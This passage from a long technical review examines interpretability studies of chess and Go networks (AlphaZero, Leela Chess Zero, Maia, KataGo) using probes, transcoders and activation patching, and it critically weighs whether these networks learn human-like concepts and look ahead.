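| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
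| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe a 10 to 20 per cent drop in accuracy on Chess960 and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their own figures, the average drop across the six concepts and three methods is only 7.6 percentage points, and the largest is 11.7. The Chess960 sample is also small. If each test paired the 40 examples of a concept with 40 counterexamples, an accuracy of 75 per cent would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so some drop is probably real, but the figures for single concepts are very rough.

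### Simpler explanations than alien concepts

The drop on Chess960 may come from the probes. A probe trained only on standard positions can pick up signs that accompany a concept there, such as a castled king, and those signs may be missing when the pieces start elsewhere. Training new probes on enough Chess960 positions would settle this. When the researchers trained probes on the positions they had, accuracy fell further in half of the 18 comparisons, which they took as a sign that these positions may be harder for the network. Accuracy fell for all six concepts with logistic regression and for three with concept vectors, but rose for all six with the neural network probe. Each of these probes had only about 32 examples of its concept in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so a low score was likely whatever the network represents.

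The study also does not report probes on the raw board or on an untrained network. If a probe on the raw board lost as much accuracy on Chess960, the drop would come from the positions, not from what the network learned.

The decline with depth is larger, from a typical accuracy of 70 to 85 per cent in the early layers to 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15. The choice of token matters here because the last layers have to produce an evaluation of a move from that token. They may discard information about knight outposts after using it, or store it at other tokens. The AlphaZero probes read a whole block at once, so they were not limited in this way, and most of their scores levelled off without falling.

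The neural network probe was meant to cover the other tokens, and its scores also fell with depth. But it scored 12 to 17 points lower than logistic regression on standard positions, even though its input included everything the logistic regression used and it could have nearly matched those scores by ignoring the other tokens. Its poor results suggest that it was hard to train on so few positions, and are weak evidence that the information was gone.

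Lomasov and colleagues also write that the transformer becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But they compared early and late layers of one trained network, not weaker and stronger players. Testing the claim would require networks of different strengths, or checkpoints from one training run, as in the AlphaZero study.

Another experiment suggests that such a network learns more than memorised patterns. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move in positions from human games. In Chess960, 99.4 per cent of its moves were legal. It played people and other programs on the website Lichess, reaching a rating of 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess.

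The transformer did worse against weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six players in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, where its rating against them was about 240 points lower. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games, while people depend on openings they have memorised. If so, the transformer lost about as much from the shuffled pieces as human players did, and like them it would depend on familiar patterns.

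The only remaining evidence for the "alien" reading is that six human concepts become harder to detect with simple probes near the output of one network. That network was trained on an engine's evaluations of positions from human games, so even a stronger result would not show the effects of self-play.

### Depth and skill in networks that imitate people

Maia-3 is a family of chess networks that predict human moves. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) trained them on fast games people played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Each network takes the players' ratings as an input, so it can predict a beginner's move or an expert's move in the same position without changes to its weights.

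Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this input to study where the network does its work. The 23-million-parameter version has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head passes information between squares. Litman removed each head in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. If the changes from all the heads in layer *l* add up to *m<sub>l</sub>*, the average depth of the computation is

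$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l l \, m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

For example, if the heads in layer 2 account for a change of 3 and those in layer 6 for a change of 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3.

Litman looked at forks that attack the king and queen together. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It increased at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces.

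Part of this shift has nothing to do with forks. Blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though they became less likely as the rating rose, so depth doesn't simply follow the network's confidence in a move. Checkmates in one, two and three moves all shifted by similar amounts, so harder puzzles didn't show a bigger shift either. The pattern of the move mattered more, and knight forks moved furthest of everything Litman measured.

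The contributions of individual heads may explain this. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two later heads contributed four to eight times more at 2500 than at 700, and at 2500 they accounted for 30 per cent of the total effect for knight forks. In the one position Litman examined, one of these later heads linked valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. Chess players would recognise this pattern, though a single position is weak evidence for what a head does.

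In Maia-3, stronger play relies more on the deeper layers, and at least some of the computation there concerns an ordinary human concept. That counts against treating depth as a sign of non-human thinking. It doesn't show that deep layers are human-like in general, because Maia-3 learned to imitate people and Litman chose to study moves that people have a name for.

Maia-2, the previous version, can encode concepts well even when it fails to use them in choosing a move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They probed it for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96 per cent and hardly changed across the 11 skill settings.

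The researchers retrained only the network's final layer, which turns its activations into moves, with a separate version for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest skill settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80.0 per cent when the new layer was trained only on activations from the highest setting. The network therefore still contained the information needed for the better move when imitating a weak player, but did not use it.

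Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) reported earlier, in *Maia-2*, that some concepts do vary with the skill setting, such as the overall evaluation of a position. The two findings are compatible, because the 172 concepts are plain facts about the current board, whereas an overall evaluation depends on judgement, which would differ between a beginner and an expert. Jiao and colleagues leave plans and long-term judgements to future work, and people and self-play programs seem most likely to differ on these concepts.

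Maia-2 has nearly the same probe scores when it plays badly as when it plays well, so a human-trained network and a self-play network could also have equal scores but use the concepts quite differently.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To find out what self-play contributes, researchers would need networks that differ only in where their training data came from. They would have to hold at least these things fixed:

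- the architecture, the size of the network and the format of its input;
- the amount of training, with several runs from different random starts, since AlphaZero's runs settled on different openings;
- the test positions, which should include both human and self-play games;
- the concept labels, the type of probe and its settings.

Playing strength is harder to hold fixed, because a network that imitates people plays roughly as well as they do, while self-play networks become much stronger. But a self-play network passes through human strength during training. Researchers could compare the human-trained network with a self-play checkpoint that plays equally well without search, and then with the finished self-play network. A difference at equal strength would suggest an effect of the training data, and one that appeared only with the finished network would suggest an effect of strength.

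Human games also differ from self-play games in both the positions that arise and the moves chosen in them. A third network, trained on human positions with an engine's preferred moves, would separate these effects. The 270-million-parameter transformer was trained on such data, but its architecture differs from both AlphaZero's and Maia-3's.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The Go study comes closest, but its two networks shared little besides the positions, comments and probes. DeepMind trained a network to imitate human players alongside AlphaGo Zero, but compared only how the two networks played and what they predicted.

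Suitable pairs of networks already exist. The original Maia has the same architecture as Leela Chess Zero but learned from human games, according to *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024). Monroe and colleagues used one design for both Maia-3 and a new Leela network, although Maia-3 also receives the players' ratings and the Leela network receives some extra information about the position. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the Leela network learned to predict the search's choices and the results of games from stored self-play data, rather than generating its own games as it learned. The pair could still be used to test whether self-play data and human data lead the same architecture to the same concepts.

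## Features found without human labels

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined, so they cannot show what AlphaZero's later blocks do after the scores for most named concepts have levelled off. In other methods, a program first splits a network's activations into parts without using labels, and researchers then look at where each part is active and try to work out what it means.

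### Thirty-six factors in each block

McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero with a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. AlphaZero's activations are never negative, and the method looks for a small set of patterns that add up to them:

1. Record one block's activations for 10,000 random positions. This gives 640,000 squares with 256 numbers each.
2. Find 36 patterns of 256 numbers (the factors) and give every square 36 weights, one per factor. Choose them so that the weighted sum of the factors comes as close as possible to each square's real activations. No factor or weight can be negative, so one factor cannot cancel another.
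3. Shade a chessboard according to one factor's weights, repeat this for 50 random positions, and look for what the dark squares have in common.

This gave 720 factors across the 20 blocks. Several tracked possible moves. In the first block, the factors for diagonal moves covered only moves towards the upper right of the board, and only up to three squares, as expected from the network's small filters. A factor in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player to move, such as capturing an undefended queen.

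Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained, though McGrath and colleagues give no count. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that activations in later blocks may no longer correspond to particular squares, or that some factors are too complex to understand without first understanding the earlier blocks. The explanations they did find are provisional. Although these held in most of the random positions, McGrath and colleagues say that an explanation needs a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

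They also followed single activations through the network, using 1.4 million grandmaster positions to measure which pieces tended to be on the board when each activation was high. One activation linked to the square e4 responded to opposing central pawns in all 20 blocks. Another responded at first to an enemy bishop in the centre, and in the last blocks to a knight on c3 attacking e4. This method can mislead. For example, one first-block activation was correlated with rooks in the corners, although it receives information only from the squares around e4. The pattern it detects occurs mostly in openings, before the rooks have moved.

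### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Thirty-six factors cannot separate hundreds of concepts, so some factors may look meaningless because they mix several. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by using more features than activations but allowing only a few features to be active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Position*: a large dataset may involve many concepts, but any single item involves few. Pins, forks and passed pawns are all common in chess, but most squares in most positions have nothing to do with any of them.

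A sparse autoencoder is a small second network. It turns a list of activations **x** into a list of feature values **z**, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert \mathbf{y} - (W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the target **y** from the features, where each column of *W* is the pattern that one feature contributes. The second term penalizes every active feature. If λ is 0.1, a feature with a value of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the largest few features.

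For a sparse autoencoder, **y** equals **x**, so the features describe the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder uses the same formula, but **x** is a layer's input and **y** is its output, so the features describe a step in the computation.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Leela Chess Zero and compared features from good and bad continuations. Probes usually work better for concepts that already have labels. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks for language models, in which classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than those trained on the original activations. Rebuilding the activations also always loses some information. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that researchers could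 not have specified in advance, though many of these are familiar once someone points them out.

### Half a million features in a Leela Chess Zero network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed inventory of features for a self-play chess program. The team studied BT4, a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero transformer that beat their 2100-rated player in all five games without search. They trained a transcoder for the part of each layer that processes squares separately, and a similar sparse replacement for the attention heads. Each has 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 are active on any one square, for a total of 491,520 features across both.

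They grouped the features they could interpret by subject: pieces on the board, where pieces can move, captures, tactics, relations between squares, the value of the position, and the start and end squares of the chosen move. For each of 21 features, they also wrote a rule and checked it by computer. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active. The table gives ten of the results.

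| What the feature is meant to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| An enemy piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The square where the network's preferred move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check by an enemy rook or queen within two moves | 98.3% | 39.5% |
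| A square next to the enemy king where the player's queen can give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

The rules work best for simple facts about pieces and less well for tactics. A precision of 67 per cent is far better than chance for something as rare as a mate threat, but the rule does not explain a third of that feature's activations. Lin and colleagues attribute the low precision partly to their test, which counts weak activations on irrelevant squares as mistakes. Some labels are also more specific than their rules. The rule for the checkmate feature in the table only requires that the queen or rook could give check on that square, and more than a third of the activations do not meet even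 that condition.

Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which the network divides one human category among several finer features, but they don't identify the finer distinctions. For example, the feature for the enemy queen's mate threats is active for only a tenth of those threats. Those cases might share a property that any club player would recognise, or one that no player has named.

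Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, also compared the features with the network's raw neurons, scoring each from 1 to 5 for how consistent its activations were and how complex the pattern was. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for consistency and 2.25 for complexity, attention features 3.73 and 2.54, and neurons 2.05 and 1.45. The method produces units that players find easier to interpret, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many features the players scored or how the features were chosen, and the averages don't show how many features made no sense to anyone. Researchers have debated for years whether single neurons are hard to interpret. Most recently, in late 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function, and inneratom-ai replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger language models need more neurons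 for each prediction.

### A missed checkmate, traced through the network

Lin and colleagues trace a decision by removing features one at a time and measuring how much the probability of a move changes. They keep the 200 features with the largest effect and test which of these affect one another.

The main example is a position where White's queen can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 per cent for a queen capture on d7. The mistake is unusual, since the network solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

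The checkmate works partly because White's bishop on d3 guards h7, so Black's king cannot take the queen. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut this link in all three, the probability of the checkmate fell from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. When they subtracted twice each feature's contribution, it fell to 0.7 per cent. The smaller drop is more realistic, because subtracting a contribution twice does more than remove it.

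The checkmate also depends on Black's knight on g7, which stops the black rook on f7 from defending h7. One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and here it is active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its value to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there. Several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off, and the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the network uses something close to the human concept of a defended piece.

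A white pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, seems to cause the mistake. Without the pawn, the network gives the checkmate 91.7 per cent. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn has nearly the same effect, raising it to 90.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the pawn's role in protecting White's queen on h3. Without the pawn feature, a feature associated with queen exchanges falls by 37 per cent, and the network becomes more inclined to move the queen. They also think the network starts to treat g7 as exposed to a rook attack, which makes the pawn capture there less attractive.

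Tests of this explanation had much smaller effects. Directly weakening the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn feature. Adding the supposed rook threat on g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8 to 32.6 per cent. The pawn feature matters, but the steps between it and the final move remain mostly unexplained.

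Lin and colleagues also traced the features behind a knight sacrifice that their 2100-rated player might well miss. The network gave the sacrifice a probability of 42.7 per cent, higher than for any other move. The features concerned opening a file for a rook, preparing a queen check and making room for a bishop, so a surprising move can rest on familiar ideas. But Lin and colleagues kept only the features they could interpret, and they don't report how many of the most influential features that included, for this move or for the missed checkmate.

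### Comparing the inventory with Maia-3's

Maia-3's features show what a similar method finds in a network trained to predict human moves. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers and obtained 8,192 features. They described the first 20 from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order of the features is arbitrary.

The published captions cover 38 of the 40 features. Monroe and colleagues marked six as not interpretable and one as only partly interpretable, which leaves 31, or 82 per cent, with a description. Because the sample is small, the true share of uninterpretable features in these layers could be from about 7 to 30 per cent. The share may be higher elsewhere in the network, since Monroe and colleagues chose these layers partly because they looked easiest to interpret. Two of the 31 descriptions give alternatives,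 such as either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn.

| | Leela Chess Zero | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Squares where the queen can give check beside the enemy king | Squares where a knight can give check |
| Mate threats | A square where the enemy queen threatens mate | An enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back row |
| Pieces in line | A check that costs a rook or queen | An enemy knight pinned by a bishop |
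| Pawn attacks | An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | A square where a pawn would attack a bishop |
| No clear match in the other list | Squares of the same colour as the king's square | A square for a knight in Queen's Gambit positions |

The two inventories look alike, with most features representing pieces, the squares they control and short tactics. Maia-3's has more features tied to particular openings and pawn structures, which could reflect its training on human games or, just as easily, how the researchers chose the features. Lin and colleagues picked theirs by hand from all 15 layers, while Monroe and colleagues took the first features in two middle layers. A fair comparison would require running the same transcoder on both networks with the same positions and counting the features in each that have no close match in the other.

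Some of the similarity may also come from the positions, since both teams trained their transcoders on games people played on Lichess. A feature that Leela Chess Zero uses only in positions people rarely reach would have had little effect on the training error, so the transcoders could easily have missed it.

### Patterns of stones in KataGo

A study of Go avoided this problem by using positions that KataGo reached when playing both sides. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for groups of stones whose combined effect on KataGo's evaluation differs from the sum of their separate effects. They did this by removing stones from the board and leaving the activations alone. For two stones, the interaction is

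$$I = v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 + v_0$$

where *v*<sub>12</sub> is White's advantage with both stones on the board, *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the values with only one of them, and *v*<sub>0</sub> is the value with neither. Suppose the advantage is 0 without the stones, 0.3 with the first, 0.4 with the second and 1.2 with both. The pair then contributes 0.5 beyond what the stones contribute separately. The full method extends this to larger groups, and also covers patterns in which any one of several stones is enough.

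The number of possible groups doubles with every stone, so Zhou and colleagues analysed ten stones at a time and treated the others as background. In 50 positions, more than 90 per cent of the possible interactions had little effect, but it still typically took between 100 and 250 interactions to account for KataGo's evaluation of a position, too many for a person to learn. The researchers therefore looked for smaller groups of stones that recurred in many interactions, and marked 50 of them with guidance from professional players.

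Many of the results matched the players' judgement. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered the group's value for White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. A few results conflicted with their judgement. In another game, three stones and a fourth favoured White by 1.34, but the same three with a different fourth stone favoured Black by 1.71. The scale is logarithmic, so in an even game these values would give White about a 79 and a 15 per cent chance of winning, respectively.

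Zhou and colleagues present the conflicts as possible new insights into Go, but the evidence is thin. They don't report how many of the 50 groups had values that matched the players' judgements. The players were also co-authors and judged the groups after seeing the values, which makes agreement easier to find. A group's value counts only interactions that include all its stones, so a strange result may come from the way the method divides credit. Removing stones also creates boards that would never occur in a game, some with far more stones of one colour than the other, and the researchers had to correct for KataGo's evaluations of such boards.

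### The features nobody has named

Researchers name a feature when they recognise what it responds to, so a list of named features will look human even if the rest of the network does not. Any alien concepts would be among the unnamed features. The most useful figure would be the share of a self-play network's features that experts cannot explain, weighted by how much each feature affects the choice of move. None of the studies of AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero or KataGo reports this figure. Maia-3's 82 per cent is the only share from anything close to a random sample, but that network learned to imitate people.

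Lin and colleagues already have most of what they would need to measure how much the unnamed features matter. They could take the 200 most influential features for each of many moves, remove the unnamed ones, and see how often the network still chose the same move. If it usually did, the unnamed features would matter little. If the network played much worse, that would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis without refuting it, because a feature can lack a name even when it doesn't represent an alien concept. Lin and colleagues mention several other possible reasons, including errors in the transcoders, concepts that need more than one feature, and their own limited understanding of chess positions.

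The features also leave part of each network unexplained. Lin and colleagues report only that their sparse replacement layers account for more than 60 per cent of the variation in every layer's output, so in the worst layers the features may miss up to 40 per cent. The missing part could be noise or something important. Substituting the sparse layers into the network and measuring how much worse it plays would help to decide, but they report no such test. Monroe and colleagues report an error of only 1.6 per cent for Maia-3, but their transcoder has no fixed limit on how many features can be active at once, which makes a low error easier to achieve.

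The methods favour concepts that people can understand. All of them look for parts that add up, and most favour descriptions that use few parts. Zhou and colleagues also tried penalising patterns of six or more stones, which they regard as memorised details of one position and too complex to teach. The penalty makes sense for teaching people Go, but it removes the kind of pattern that someone looking for alien concepts would want to examine.

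Many of the unexplained factors in AlphaZero's later blocks may be steps in choosing a move rather than concepts alien to humans. In Leela Chess Zero, the features that affect a move become concentrated on the squares where it starts and ends, and by the last layer almost all of their effect is there. If AlphaZero's network does something similar, that might explain why many of its late factors are hard to recognise from a picture of the board. McGrath and colleagues' factors also describe one position at a time, so a plan that takes several moves would appear only in fragments. This is one reason Schut and colleagues drew their concept vectors from AlphaZero's search.

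## Interventions that test whether the network uses what it represents

McGrath and colleagues could read mate threats from AlphaZero's activations, but their probe could not show whether the network considers the opponent's next move or uses information about the threat to choose its own. Lin and colleagues used interventions to test the influence of single features in Leela Chess Zero. Other researchers intervened on an older version of that network to test whether it works out future moves before choosing the current one, even without search.

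### Activation patching in one position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) explains its method with a position in which White can force checkmate in two moves. White first puts a knight on g6, checking the king on h8. Black has to take the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then gives mate from h4. Anything on h6 would block the rook's line to the king, and the sacrifice would fail.

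Activation patching compares these two versions of the position:

1. Run the network on the original position and note the probability of the knight move.
2. Run it on the altered position, with h6 occupied, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original again, but at one layer replace one square's activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish as usual, and see how far the probability of the knight move has changed.

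A large fall means the replaced activations contained information that the move depended on and that differed between the two positions. The method suits this network because it is a transformer that has separate activations for each of the 64 squares and scores a move using only the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

In the example, h6 mattered most in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The h6 and g6 results follow from the set-up, since the positions differ only on h6 and the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6. The h4 result is surprising because the square is empty and White's rook reaches it only on the second move.

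### How the puzzles were chosen

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one winning move at every turn. They wanted positions that simple pattern recognition wouldn't solve, so they filtered the puzzles with a tiny network of 390,000 parameters; the network under study had 109 million. They discarded any puzzle in which the tiny network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the moves the player had to find. They kept the rest only if the larger network gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the tiny one gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent.

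The tiny network also helped to choose the altered positions. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that cut the larger network's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but hardly changed the tiny network's. A weak player would therefore tend to overlook the differences between the original and altered positions.

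The researchers measured effects in log odds:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the winning first move. In layer 10, patching the square of the player's second move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The comparison excluded the altered square and the squares of the player's two moves, and used the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. That effect averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

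The opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way, although a person calculating the line would think about it. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best defence doesn't make the first move look any worse.

### Attention heads that connect the two moves

If the choice to play the knight to g6 depends on information about h4, attention heads must carry that information from h4 to g6. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, and this weight controls how much information passes from one square to the other. Of the network's 360 heads, L12H12, in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect when patched.

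In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest attention weight in head L12H12 linked the square of the second move to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route from the second move to the first.

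Other heads follow the way pieces move. From random examples, the researchers identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In the heads for the piece that would land on the second-move square, they then blocked information leaving that square. In the example, blocking it in the rook heads would hide what a rook on h4 attacks. They kept the link to the rook's present square so that the network could still represent the move itself.

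They ran this test on puzzles that continue beyond the second move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, made little difference. This is good evidence that the network works out what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached. However, the input for each square already lists the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network only had to learn which moves belong to which piece.

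### Predicting the second move

The researchers also trained a probe to name the square of the player's second move. It takes the first move as given and scores every square *y* by comparing its activations with those of the first move's square:

$$\text{score}(y) = \mathbf{h}_y^{\top} A \, \mathbf{h}_{\text{first}} + c$$

Here **h** is a square's list of activations, and training sets the matrix *A* and the constant *c*. The probe picks the square with the highest score. On puzzles held back from training, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time using activations from after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

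The probe could be this accurate because the researchers kept only puzzles that the network solves and that have a predictable line of play. An untrained network is also an easy control to beat, because activations that recorded only which squares each piece attacks would help a probe guess the second move, whether or not the network had computed that move in advance. The probe's result is therefore more convincing alongside the interventions than alone.

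### Longer and branching lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the player's third and fourth moves, using the same puzzles and 2,200 longer ones. Patching the square of the third move affected the first move in most groups of puzzles. The effect was strongest when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved to a different square. It was weakest when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

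The same ordering held for the player's second move and, less clearly, for the fourth. For the fourth move the effect was small, and a probe predicted the move's square only slightly better than in an untrained network. Cruz infers that the network uses similar mechanisms at different depths, which would make them more general than a list of memorised tactics. Cruz also describes the network as looking up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's turn as a move, but the evidence for the seventh is weak.

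The heads were also specialised. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by up to 0.73 in short puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, but had much less effect in other short puzzles. L12H12 was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17 was more important in longer lines that did not.

Jenner and colleagues had studied only single lines of play, so Cruz looked for positions in which the network gave the first moves of two different lines a probability of at least 30 per cent each. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 met this condition and also had clear continuations and a main line that did not end in mate. Patching the second-move square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely.

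Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternatives. The result does show that how strongly the network favors each candidate move depends on what would follow it. But all the move probabilities must add up to one, so making one of two leading candidates less likely raises the probability of the other, even if the network never compares the lines. L12H12 seemed to process the two lines separately. The groups in Cruz's charts are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

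Cruz also composed positions in which two first moves each force mate in two. Even in simple ones, the network sometimes chose neither. Cruz suggests that the training data may never have included such positions, because none appeared among the Lichess puzzles. But those puzzles are supposed to have a single winning move, so the lack of such positions among them is weak evidence about the training games. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the network's look-ahead is less general than a person's, since a club player who calculates either line will find the mate.

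### Correct solutions that the final layers override

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solves, so they could not see what happens when it looks ahead correctly but plays a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* covers these cases in the same network. The paper computes move probabilities with the later layers' contributions switched off, which shows the move the network would choose at each stage. It then collects 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not, along with a matching set of 23,601 solved puzzles.

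In one of these puzzles, Black wins by giving up a rook with a capture on g4. The table shows how the probabilities of this move and two safer rook moves change through the network.

| Move | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 (winning) | 71.7% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Rook to f1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 23.0% |

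When the researchers gave the network the position after the capture, its value output put Black's chance of winning at 97.9 per cent. After the move to f1, it put Black's chance of losing at 73.6 per cent. Across the collection, the value output rated the position after the correct move as better in 97.0 per cent of the puzzles.

The earlier layers might have found these moves by luck, since they tend to favour captures and checks, and most of the solutions are captures, checks or both. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments. The second-move square again had an outsized effect, and removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted the second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

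They also tested the L12H12 link in puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the link displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore contributes to many of the solutions that were lost. In the other puzzles the correct move stayed first, either because other routes carry the same information or because the move ranked first for simpler reasons.

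About 87 per cent of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they worked out which change in the activations would weaken the final output's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish 8's formula. They then shifted the activations at layer 13 in that direction by half their average size.

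This recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, with the strength of the push chosen on one half and tested on the other, the solve rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. Random directions helped much less. But the push also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, so it did more than recover solutions the network had already found. It made the network's play bolder in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The researchers also chose the direction for its effect on the output, so the result doesn't show that the network represents safety as a concept.

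The training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. When the researchers ran the self-play search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its simulations, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. A preference for keeping material is probably right in most games but wrong in these puzzles. A chess pupil who spots a sacrifice but doesn't trust it can check the line again, but the network without search has only one pass through its layers.

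### How Leela Zero reads ladders

The clearest intervention in Go concerns what human players call a ladder breaker. This is a stone the defender already has in a ladder's path, which makes the ladder fail. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how Leela Zero's network detects one. The network has 40 blocks, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

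Du built 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. Without one, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7 per cent. With one, it gave 3.4 per cent. (Both figures are averages taken on a logarithmic scale.) Du then copied activations from the position with the breaker into the one without, and measured how much of the difference this reproduced:

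$$\text{share} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{clear}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{clear}}}$$

When Du replaced a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks, it accounted for 79.9 per cent of the effect. Changing these 1,805 numbers is enough to bring the ladder move down from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7 per cent.

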